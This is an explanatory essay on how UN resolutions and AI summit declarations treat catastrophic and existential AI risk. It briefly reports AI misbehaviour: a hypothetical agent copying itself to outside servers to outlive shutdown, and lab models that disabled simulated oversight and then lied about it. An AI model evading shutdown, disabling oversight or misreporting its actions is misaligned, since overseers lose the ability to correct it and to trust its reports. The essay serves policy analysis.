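# Catastrophic and existential AI risk in United Nations texts: the record and the arguments

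## What is catastrophic AI risk, and which UN bodies could deal with it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes, or helps someone cause, harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems in many countries. The United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, has several bodies that could address it. In 2025 its members added two that deal only with AI, a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting of governments and others, but gave neither the power to regulate. The significance of a UN text on catastrophic risk depends on what the term means in that text and on what the body that issued it can do.

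### How large is a catastrophe?

Researchers have not agreed on how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office, collects the thresholds they use. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation chose the death of 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Kemp and colleagues chose 25%, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to single out catastrophes without historical precedent.

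The choice of threshold matters because two governments could sign the same sentence about "catastrophic" AI risk with events in mind that differ in size by a factor of 80. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of humanity. That is ten times the lowest threshold but only about half the 10% threshold. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary, though they adopt it in their own working definition. They reserve "catastrophic risk", without "global", for smaller disasters. The definition at the top has no number because a strict 10% rule would leave out a repeat of 1918.

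An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most researchers treat existential risks as the extreme end of catastrophic risks. For example, losing a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. This definition is also imprecise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value, and thinks it is not completely clear what the concept means.

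### Misuse, accident and loss of control

An AI catastrophe could happen in different ways, depending on what the people involved want and how much control they still have over the system.

Misuse is when someone wants to cause harm and an AI system does what they ask. An example would be a small group with little training using an AI model to learn how to grow and release a dangerous virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

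In an accident, nobody intends harm, and people could switch the system off if they noticed the problem in time. For example, electricity operators in a dozen countries might all rely on AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) built on the same underlying model. An unusual weather pattern could then lead every agent to make the same wrong decision on the same night. Bengio and colleagues discuss such correlated failures but note that evidence of them in deployed systems remains limited.

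Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent that runs a company's data centres might have acquired a goal in training that its developers never intended. It could make hidden copies of itself on outside servers, which would keep running after engineers shut down the original. Researchers have seen small parts of this behaviour in the laboratory. In one set of experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could lead to human extinction. Others reply that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

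Definitions of loss of control vary as much as those of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that escaped its operators for an afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but not Bengio and colleagues'. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, actionable definition in AI research and other safety-critical industries and found none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a useful scale: "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does severe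 harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control does severe harm that they can hardly interrupt. The paper also distinguishes active loss of control, as in the data-centre example, from a passive kind in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

The categories overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. It is still useful to separate them because they need different remedies. For example, a rule that keeps terrorists from getting dangerous help from AI would not protect the electricity grid from AI failures.

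### The bodies

Every UN member state sits in the General Assembly, where each has one vote and none has a veto. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the UN's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. Decisions on important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, and most other decisions need a simple majority. The Assembly also creates subsidiary bodies and approves the UN budget.

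The General Assembly does much of its drafting in Main Committees, on which all member states also sit. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, which makes it the obvious place for AI in weapons. The Second Committee handles economic and development questions, such as poorer countries' access to technology. Each sends draft resolutions, which are not binding, to the full Assembly. A civilian AI model that escapes its developer's control fits neither committee's subject neatly. The Assembly bypassed the committees when it created its two AI bodies in 2025 through resolution 79/325, which sets out their terms of reference.

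The Security Council deals with international peace and security. It has fifteen members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto any decision that is not procedural. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so of the bodies discussed here, only the Council can place a new obligation on every state at once.

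The Secretary-General, currently António Guterres, heads the UN's staff. He can publish reports, make proposals and appeals, and convene advisers. None of this binds states, but it can lead them to act. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the new Panel, Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and a year later its members proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, which the member states then created.

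The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They produce one report a year and may also produce shorter thematic briefs. The Assembly requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may assess how serious a danger is but may not tell governments what to do about it. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions possible "catastrophic outcomes", but the Panel states in it that the document does not represent the UN's views. The phrase is therefore the experts' own, and no government has agreed to it.

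The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. Its two co-chairs write their own summary of each session, which states do not negotiate. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The Dialogue, like the Panel, has no power to make or enforce rules.

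### How a text gets made

Member states negotiate the wording of a UN resolution before they adopt it. For resolution 79/325, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica in November 2024 as co-facilitators, the diplomats who write the drafts and look for compromises. They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). *AI governance cooperation* (2025), a blog post, lists an outline in February, a "zero draft" in March and then five revisions. The co-facilitators built the second revision from delegations' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement, according to their June letter on the United Nations (2025) website.

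On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under "silence procedure", which meant that the text would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision appeared two weeks later, which suggests that a delegation did object.

Resolutions can become less ambitious as they are negotiated. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* tracks the changes to paragraph 8. The third revision provided for consultations on a further resolution about AI governance, and the fourth provided for negotiations on a declaration. The adopted paragraph has only the "common understandings", so the final version alone doesn't show that a stronger follow-up was once proposed.

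The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, meaning that no state insisted on a vote, though some may have disliked the text. If a state does insist, the Assembly votes and the majority decides. According to Minkara, this happened in February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the Panel's members. Facilitators usually prefer consensus, but seeking it often makes texts vaguer. In a guide for delegates, editors at the United Nations (2018) acknowledge that negotiators sometimes deliberately use "constructive ambiguity" to reach agreement. The editors then help to preserve "the desired level of vagueness" in all six official languages.

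A resolution normally has two parts. Preambular paragraphs come first, are unnumbered, and open with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting with concern". They give background and reasons but decide nothing. Operative paragraphs are numbered and open with a verb such as "Decides", "Requests" or "Urges". A numbered paragraph may still contain no action, because the editors' list of common operative verbs also includes "Notes with concern" and "Recognizes". The preamble can matter in practice. In resolution 79/325, the limit that keeps the Panel and the Dialogue out of military AI appears only in a preambular paragraph, but the UN treats it as part of the Panel's mandate.

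### Why "Decides" does not bind a government

States are generally free to ignore even the most firmly worded operative paragraph of a General Assembly resolution. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly makes "recommendations" to members, whereas members have promised to "accept and carry out" the decisions of the Security Council. An Assembly paragraph reading "Decides that all States shall test their most capable AI models" would therefore still be a recommendation, despite its wording.

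The Assembly can, however, direct the UN itself. It can found bodies, instruct the Secretary-General and set each member's share of the organisation's expenses, which members must pay. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly requested the Secretary-General to hold an open call for Panel members, and the UN received more than 2,600 applications. In the same resolution, the Assembly only encouraged states to support the new bodies with voluntary contributions, and any state may decline.

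General Assembly resolutions still have political and moral influence because the Assembly includes every UN member state, according to *UN System, Explained* (2025) by the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. To create a legal duty, though, states need a treaty, which binds those that join it, or a binding decision of the Security Council.

### A test for UN wording

Almost every UN text on AI now mentions risk, so it helps to ask how far the wording goes. The examples below are invented versions of the same sentence about AI.

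| How far the wording goes | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Silence | "Recognizing that artificial intelligence can contribute to sustainable development," |
| General wording | "Recognizing that artificial intelligence can contribute to sustainable development but may also pose risks," |
| Named catastrophic risk | "Recognizing that people may lose control of highly capable artificial intelligence systems, with mass loss of life as a possible result," |
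| Promised process | "Requests the Panel to prepare a brief on loss of control of artificial intelligence systems, and decides to discuss it next year;" |
| Operative provision | "Each State shall order a developer in its territory to halt an artificial intelligence system within 24 hours of a test in which the system evades shutdown, and shall admit international inspectors to confirm the halt." |

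An operative provision has an actor, a duty, a trigger and a check. In the last row, the actor is the state where the developer works, the duty is to order a halt, the trigger is the failed test, and the check is the inspection. Without the trigger, a government can always say that the time to act has not come, and no other government can tell whether the halt took place unless there is a check.

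The test measures content, not legal force. If the Assembly reworded the last sentence to begin with "Calls upon", the actor, trigger and check would remain, but the duty would become a recommendation. The same sentence in a treaty would bind the states that joined. The term "operative paragraph" refers only to a paragraph's place in a resolution, so an operative paragraph is not necessarily an operative provision.

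A text can also skip rows of the table. In resolution 79/325, for example, states promised a process without naming any catastrophic risk. They asked the Panel to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" and left the choice of risks to the experts.

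## Where does the phrase "risks of shared concern" come from?

The phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed in November 2023 at an AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The summit was not a UN meeting, and neither the declaration nor any of the later summit texts is a UN text. The host of such a summit decides whom to invite. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, about a seventh of the UN's membership, and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration has no legal force, but the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, both endorsed its sentence about catastrophic harm.

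### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The declaration opens with AI in daily life, including housing, jobs, health and justice, and then lists issues such as fairness, bias and privacy, all of which the signatories call "critically important". They then turn to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and warn of its "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They set no threshold for "catastrophic" and do not mention human extinction. They name two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that a system does something other than what people wanted. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

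The phrase appears near the end, in a short agenda on frontier AI. The first item is "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and building a common scientific understanding of them. The second is for countries to develop their own policies on these risks, while recognising that "our approaches may differ".

The word "identifying" left the list of risks open, so no signatory had to accept that any particular risk belonged on it. A government that feared an engineered pandemic, one that feared fake videos before its elections, and one that doubted an AI system would ever escape human control could all sign, and each could tell its voters that the declaration reflected its priorities. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the wording on rights, bias and privacy, though vague, acknowledged people who worried more about AI's immediate effects than about a rogue machine. The concern also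 has to be shared only among the signatories, unlike the "common concern of humankind" in climate law.

The signatories mostly promised to study these risks. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text. No government committed to testing a model, halting one or reporting to the others. Their most definite statement about the future is that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". The declaration reaches the fourth step of the five-step test because it names a catastrophic risk and promises a process. It has an actor ("we") and a loose duty to cooperate, but no trigger and no check.

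An earlier draft was blunter. Bloomberg reporters Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted a version dated 16 October, about two weeks before the summit. In that version, catastrophic harm stemmed from the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which became "most significant capabilities" in the final text. "Potentially dangerous" also became "potentially harmful". The draft included a sentence in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", but the final text mentions only "issues of control".

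That last change probably did the most to widen the agreement. A government that regards power-seeking AI as fantasy can still agree to "issues of control", because an ordinary malfunction would count as one. The changes left the word "catastrophic" in place. Milligan and Deutsch wrote before the changes were made, so their report does not show who wanted them. The European Commission probably did not, since they describe it as keen to see loss of control covered.

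According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies on the summit's second day to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing models. China was not part of this smaller group.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Governments have held three more summits, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At Seoul the leaders signed a declaration, and ministers issued a longer statement the next day. The wording on risk was most specific in that ministerial statement and has weakened at each summit since.

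| Text | Who endorsed it | Closest thing to a sentence on severe risk | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Named catastrophic risk, promised process |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | "particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI" | General wording |
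| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Named risks, promised process with a target date |
| Paris statement | 61 countries and blocs | "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | General wording |
| New Delhi declaration | 89 countries and organisations | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" | Silence on catastrophic risk |

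The leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) is the milder of the two Seoul texts. In it, the leaders point to the responsibility of AI developers and support creating AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. The signatories are the ten countries and the European Union that met the companies on the second day of the Bletchley summit.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but it went further by describing what a dangerous model might do. The model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The statement does not specify how many people might die, but these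 are the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments can test models for them more readily than for "catastrophic harm" in general, which has no test.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Such a threshold is a trigger, one of the four parts of an operative provision. Even if governments had agreed on one, they would still have needed a duty to act once a model crossed it, and someone to check.

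The sharper wording may be partly explained by who took part. Britain, which had made safety the theme at Bletchley, co-chaired the Seoul summit. China attended the ministerial meetings but stayed out of the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. The ministers also cite an interim scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. These facts are consistent with a more specific text, but they don't prove what caused it.

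The strongest clause to come out of Seoul came from companies rather than governments. Twenty companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise specifies who must do what, and when, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety framework they had promised.

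The governments' text from the Paris summit no longer mentioned catastrophic risk. The signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul on safety, but the only risks they committed to keep addressing were those to information integrity, which mostly means disinformation. The summit let the threshold plan lapse without mentioning thresholds, though France, the host, had signed the plan in Seoul less than nine months earlier.

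The organisers of the Paris summit seem to have wanted it to focus on something other than catastrophic risk. *Leaked*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, printed a draft statement dated 30 January and reported that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. France also invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus harder. Last-minute bargaining does not explain the passage on risk, which is identical in the leaked draft and in the version sent to EU governments on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced,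 draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) found that successive drafts did scale back other parts, on human rights, job protections and the environment, while giving UN bodies more prominence.

The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Only the British objection comes close to a complaint that the text was too weak on danger. China, which was not part of the Seoul agreements, signed the statement.

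In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the Paris text's move away from talk of existential threats and towards what they considered common concerns.

At Bletchley in 2023, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of frontier risks. The declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi says only that it "remains important" to deepen understanding of "potential security aspects", which it does not specify. As CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out, the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The remedies it offers are "industry-led voluntary measures", technical tools and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

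Negotiators had settled this passage at least nine days before the declaration's date, because it already appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February. They had earlier changed the name of a planned shared library of testing tools from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons", according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by DGA Group, an advisory firm. DGA Group suspects outside pressure but does not say where it came from.

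US opposition to global governance of AI is an obvious possible reason for the summit's different theme. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejects such governance. But the United States signed the declaration, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes this to its voluntary, non-binding terms. India also had its own reasons for choosing the theme. It was the first host from the Global South, and its priority was to spread AI's benefits to countries that fear exclusion from them. The resulting declaration has the longest list of endorsers so far, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Britain. CEPA considers this breadth deliberate, since the declaration creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The International Fund for Agricultural Development,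 a UN agency, also endorsed it, but that does not make it a UN text.

### Did the promise to study produce anything?

Critics argue that wording like this commits no one. Jessica Galissaire, whom Euronews (2025) interviewed after Paris, blamed the number of countries involved, saying they look for the "smallest common denominator" and often end up with platitudes. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, also used the word "platitudes" about the leaked Paris draft, and told Transformer that it had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. The Seoul thresholds are better evidence for the critics than these remarks. Ministers from 27 countries set themselves a task and a target date, and when the date passed, none of them had to give an explanation.

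The reply is that the early summits had lasting results. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit Bletchley and Seoul with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, the company commitments, an international scientific report and national safety institutes, including those of Britain and the United States. They argue that regular meetings with heads of government created deadlines that officials and companies took seriously, which gave safety teams inside the companies more influence. Their memo is limited as evidence because it was written before Paris and covers only the two summits at which safety was a main theme, and because one co-author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report.

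The report is still the clearest success. Before Bletchley, Britain had proposed a yearly "state of the science" review, in which experts nominated by participating countries would summarise existing research. Milligan and Deutsch found the proposal in the papers accompanying the October draft. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support further reports. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from over a hundred people, came out a week before Paris, and a second edition followed before New Delhi. The report is separate from the work of the UN's Scientific Panel.

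It is harder to judge how much of this the Bletchley wording caused. The declaration does not mention a yearly report or a safety institute. The signatories only resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety and to develop "relevant public sector capability". The report came from a specific British plan. The wording played a modest part, though a larger one than the critics allow, by giving that plan a purpose that other governments, including China's, had already accepted.

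The institutes have also outlasted the language, though under new names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to Brookings, still convenes an international network of institutes. China has set up a counterpart, though CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently.

So governments largely kept the promise to study the risks, but did much less with the results. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of the new report to a back room. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the AFP news agency it was "not completely inconsequential" that "there are any commitments at all" from New Delhi, and that countries should now turn such voluntary agreements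 into binding law (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the next session of the UN's Global Dialogue. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists Switzerland's two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

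## What do General Assembly texts say about catastrophic AI risk?

The General Assembly includes every UN member state, whereas a summit declaration shows only what the host's guests agreed on. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted the four resolutions that make up the core of its record on AI, and it did not name a catastrophic risk from AI in any of them. In one, the Pact for the Future, heads of state and government warned of "catastrophic and existential risks" in general, but they did not link the warning to AI.

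For each text, the table gives the passage that comes closest to addressing severe AI risk and the text's result on the five-step test, which runs from silence to an operative provision. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact, but it has its own row because its wording and scope differ.

| Text | Adoption | Closest wording on severe AI risk | Place | Non-military AI only? | Result on the test |
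|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Without a vote | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" | Preamble | Yes | General wording |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Without a vote | "could pose potential risks and challenges" | Preamble | Yes | General wording |
| Pact for the Future, September 2024 | Without a vote | "existing and potential risks associated with the military applications of artificial intelligence" | Action 27, under "We decide to" | No | General wording on AI, promised process |
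| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Without a vote, with the Pact | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | Opening statement | Yes | General wording, promised process |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Without a vote | "opportunities, risks and impacts" | Operative paragraph 1 | Yes | General wording, promised process |

### An American resolution and a Chinese one

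The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), does not use the word "catastrophic". The United States led the resolution, better known as 78/265, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. It had more than 120 co-sponsors by then, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Of the 55 co-sponsors of the draft ten days earlier, 19 were among the 28 countries at Bletchley, where they had endorsed a sentence about "catastrophic" harm from AI less than five months before.

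The closest the General Assembly texts came to mentioning catastrophic risk was a list in the preamble of what could go wrong if people design or use AI improperly or maliciously. Most of the list concerns development and rights: slower progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (17 goals that the UN set for 2030), wider digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information and intrusions on privacy. The last item is that such conduct could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". This wording doesn't indicate scale, so readers could take it to cover anything from a warehouse accident or a wave of phishing emails to an engineered pandemic.

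Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, used stronger language when she introduced the resolution, saying that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that distort political debate, so she does not seem to have meant human extinction. The governments that adopted the resolution agreed to its text, not to her remarks.

The operative paragraphs deal with safety more than the preamble suggests. In paragraph 6 the UN General Assembly encourages states to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment, channels through which users and outsiders can report incidents, physical security for AI systems, and the sharing of information about risks, including those of "advanced artificial intelligence systems". The information is to be shared in order to "identify, understand and act" on risks, which is very close to the Bletchley signatories' resolve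 to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The drafters may not have borrowed the phrase, but the similarity suggests that some of the frontier AI agenda carried over into the General Assembly's text without the word "catastrophic".

All of these measures would help against a catastrophe, but none is a firm commitment. The Assembly "encourages" states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. On testing, it encourages them to encourage effective measures, provided that the measures also promote innovation. A government that did nothing about testing could claim to have considered the matter and found action inappropriate to its circumstances.

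Paragraph 5 is much closer to an operative provision. In it the Assembly calls on all member states to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights" or that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. This has an actor, a duty and something like a trigger, but no check, since each state decides for itself which risks are undue. "Calls upon" also makes it a recommendation. A broad reading would cover catastrophic risk, because a system that might kill millions of people plainly endangers their right to life. But the paragraph covers the use of a system, not its development, and a model could help cause a disaster by escaping from a laboratory before anyone had put it to use. The paragraph does show that 193 governments could agree on a provision of this kind, at least when the subject was human rights.

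Just over three months later, on 1 July 2024, the Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, again without a vote. ABC News reported that it had over 140 sponsors (*UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*).

Resolution 78/311 repeats the American sentence about improper or malicious design and use almost word for word, but shortens its ending. In the American version, such conduct creates risks that could have a long list of specific effects, including some involving accidents and malicious actors. The Chinese version replaces that list with "could pose potential risks and challenges", where "could" and "potential" make the same hedge.

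The resolution's subject partly explains this, since a text about helping countries catch up in AI is not an obvious place to list its dangers. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, described the American text as more general and his own as focused on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI.

Resolution 78/311 uses the phrase "noting with concern" twice, once about digital divides that keep widening and once about actions inconsistent with international law that could hinder AI development and global cooperation. The second use fits China's complaints about American restrictions. ABC News reported that, at the time of the vote, Fu strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The concern in 78/311 is therefore mostly that some countries will get too little AI. The resolution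 contains little other wording on risk. Its first operative paragraph includes "minimizing its risks" among its aims, and in the seventh the UN General Assembly encourages states to consider both benefits and risks before they expand the use of tools such as open-source AI.

Both resolutions leave out military AI. The preamble to 78/265 limits "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems to non-military ones, and the preamble to 78/311 states that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The exclusion matters because some of the Assembly's more specific language on danger concerns military AI. In late 2024, for example, the First Committee approved a text on military AI that mentions arms races, miscalculation and the escalation of conflict, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military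 Domain*.

### The Pact names catastrophe, and the Compact does not

In September 2024, heads of state and government adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Pact is a programme of 56 "actions" on subjects from poverty to outer space, with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) contains all three texts. The library record for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) lists it as resolution 79/1, adopted without a vote on 22 September.

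That consensus was strained. According to the meeting record (UN General Assembly, 2024), Russia proposed an amendment and warned that it would dissociate itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact if the amendment failed. The Russian delegate said that the "collective West" was pressuring the Global South and that the UN's intergovernmental nature was under threat.

In the Pact's second paragraph, which serves as a preamble, the leaders declare, "We are confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", and add that human choices cause many of these. They do not define either term, list the risks or set a threshold of deaths or damage. A little further on they call poverty "the greatest global challenge" and climate change one of the greatest challenges of the time, so a government that puts development first can find its own priority ranked above catastrophic risk.

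Particular catastrophes appear only in the numbered actions. In Action 25 the leaders recognise that a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind" and make removing the danger of such a war their immediate goal. In Action 26 they agree to develop measures against biological weapons, "including possible legally binding measures", and to improve preparations for biological risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

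AI comes next, in Action 27, in weaker wording. The leaders decide to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of military AI and to press on with talks about lethal autonomous weapons. They do not describe what might happen if the assessment turned out badly. The action's title refers only to risks from "misuse", which leaves out loss of control and accidents, although the same leaders had considered accidents when addressing biological risks.

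Earlier UN documents show this order of attention too. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, published a study of how often UN documents mention existential risks to humanity. They found 97 mentions, of which 67, or 69%, concerned nuclear war. The count shows how often diplomats wrote about a danger, not how seriously governments took it, and diplomats write most often about dangers that already have their own committees and yearly resolutions. The study came out before every text in the table above, so it is evidence of the UN's habits when AI arrived on the agenda, not of what it has done about AI since.

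Action 54 of the Pact comes close to defining a catastrophe. In it, governments define "complex global shocks" as events with "severely disruptive and adverse consequences for a significant proportion of countries" and of the world's population, with effects in several sectors at once. Armed conflict does not count by itself. The action does not mention AI, but if AI agents shut down the power grids of 60 countries on one night, the event would fit this definition. Governments asked only that the Secretary-General "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response to such shocks, within existing authorities. The action places no duty on states to prevent them.

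In the preamble to the Declaration on Future Generations, the leaders define future generations as those that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet". This definition assumes that future people will exist, even though the declaration might seem the natural place to address existential risk, which threatens people not yet born more than anyone.

Governments dealt with civilian AI in the Global Digital Compact. Near the start, the leaders recognise that fast-moving technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that people need to identify and reduce these risks and keep technology under human oversight. Of all the sentences about technology in these texts, this one probably leaves the most room for catastrophic risk, because it concerns humanity as a whole and allows for dangers that nobody has yet identified. But it covers emerging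 technologies generally, and AI has its own section some ten pages later.

In that section, Objective 5, governments say they "urgently need" to assess and address the impact, opportunities and risks of AI systems, but the risks are now to "sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals". The harms they specify are possible negative effects on jobs and the environment. They commit to promote "robust human oversight" of AI, alongside transparency and accountability. The section does not mention mass death, weapons that AI might help someone build, or systems that people cannot stop. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear.

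So "humanity" in the opening becomes "individuals" in the section on AI, which affects how the text can be used. The wording of Objective 5 clearly covers a biased system refusing a woman a loan. It is harder to apply to the risk of a hundred countries losing electricity at the same time, though one could argue that a collapse on that scale would affect everyone's well-being.

The leaders also confined the Compact's commitments to "the non-military domain", whereas the Pact deals with military AI in Action 27. Together the two texts cover both fields, but the same general-purpose frontier model can be used in either. It can help with a company's accounts, a ministry's war plans or a terrorist's purchases.

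The leaders acknowledged catastrophic risks in the Pact, unknown technological risks in the Compact's opening, and an urgent need to assess AI in Objective 5. An official can fairly cite all three to argue that the UN should take up catastrophic AI risk. But the governments did not connect these statements in the texts, and a government that disliked the argument could point this out.

The reason they left them separate is harder to establish. The simplest explanation is that the Compact is a development text. The leaders describe it as "development-oriented" in its principles, and the UN's development goals appear in brackets after almost every commitment. Governments may also have found the Pact's warning easy to accept because it was so broad. A government can agree that existential risks are rising while thinking only of nuclear weapons or the climate. To write that AI might cause a catastrophe,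 it would have to take a side on a question that experts still disagree about. Both explanations could be true, and the Compact's drafting history does not support one over the other.

The 15 May 2024 revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) has almost the same first lines as the final text. The edits to those lines all concern development. For instance, negotiators added "in particular developing countries" to the sentence on countries with pressing needs and dropped a line from the opening about leaving no one behind. These lines do not show whether anyone proposed stronger language on AI, or who would have opposed it.

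### How "early warnings" left the Panel's mandate

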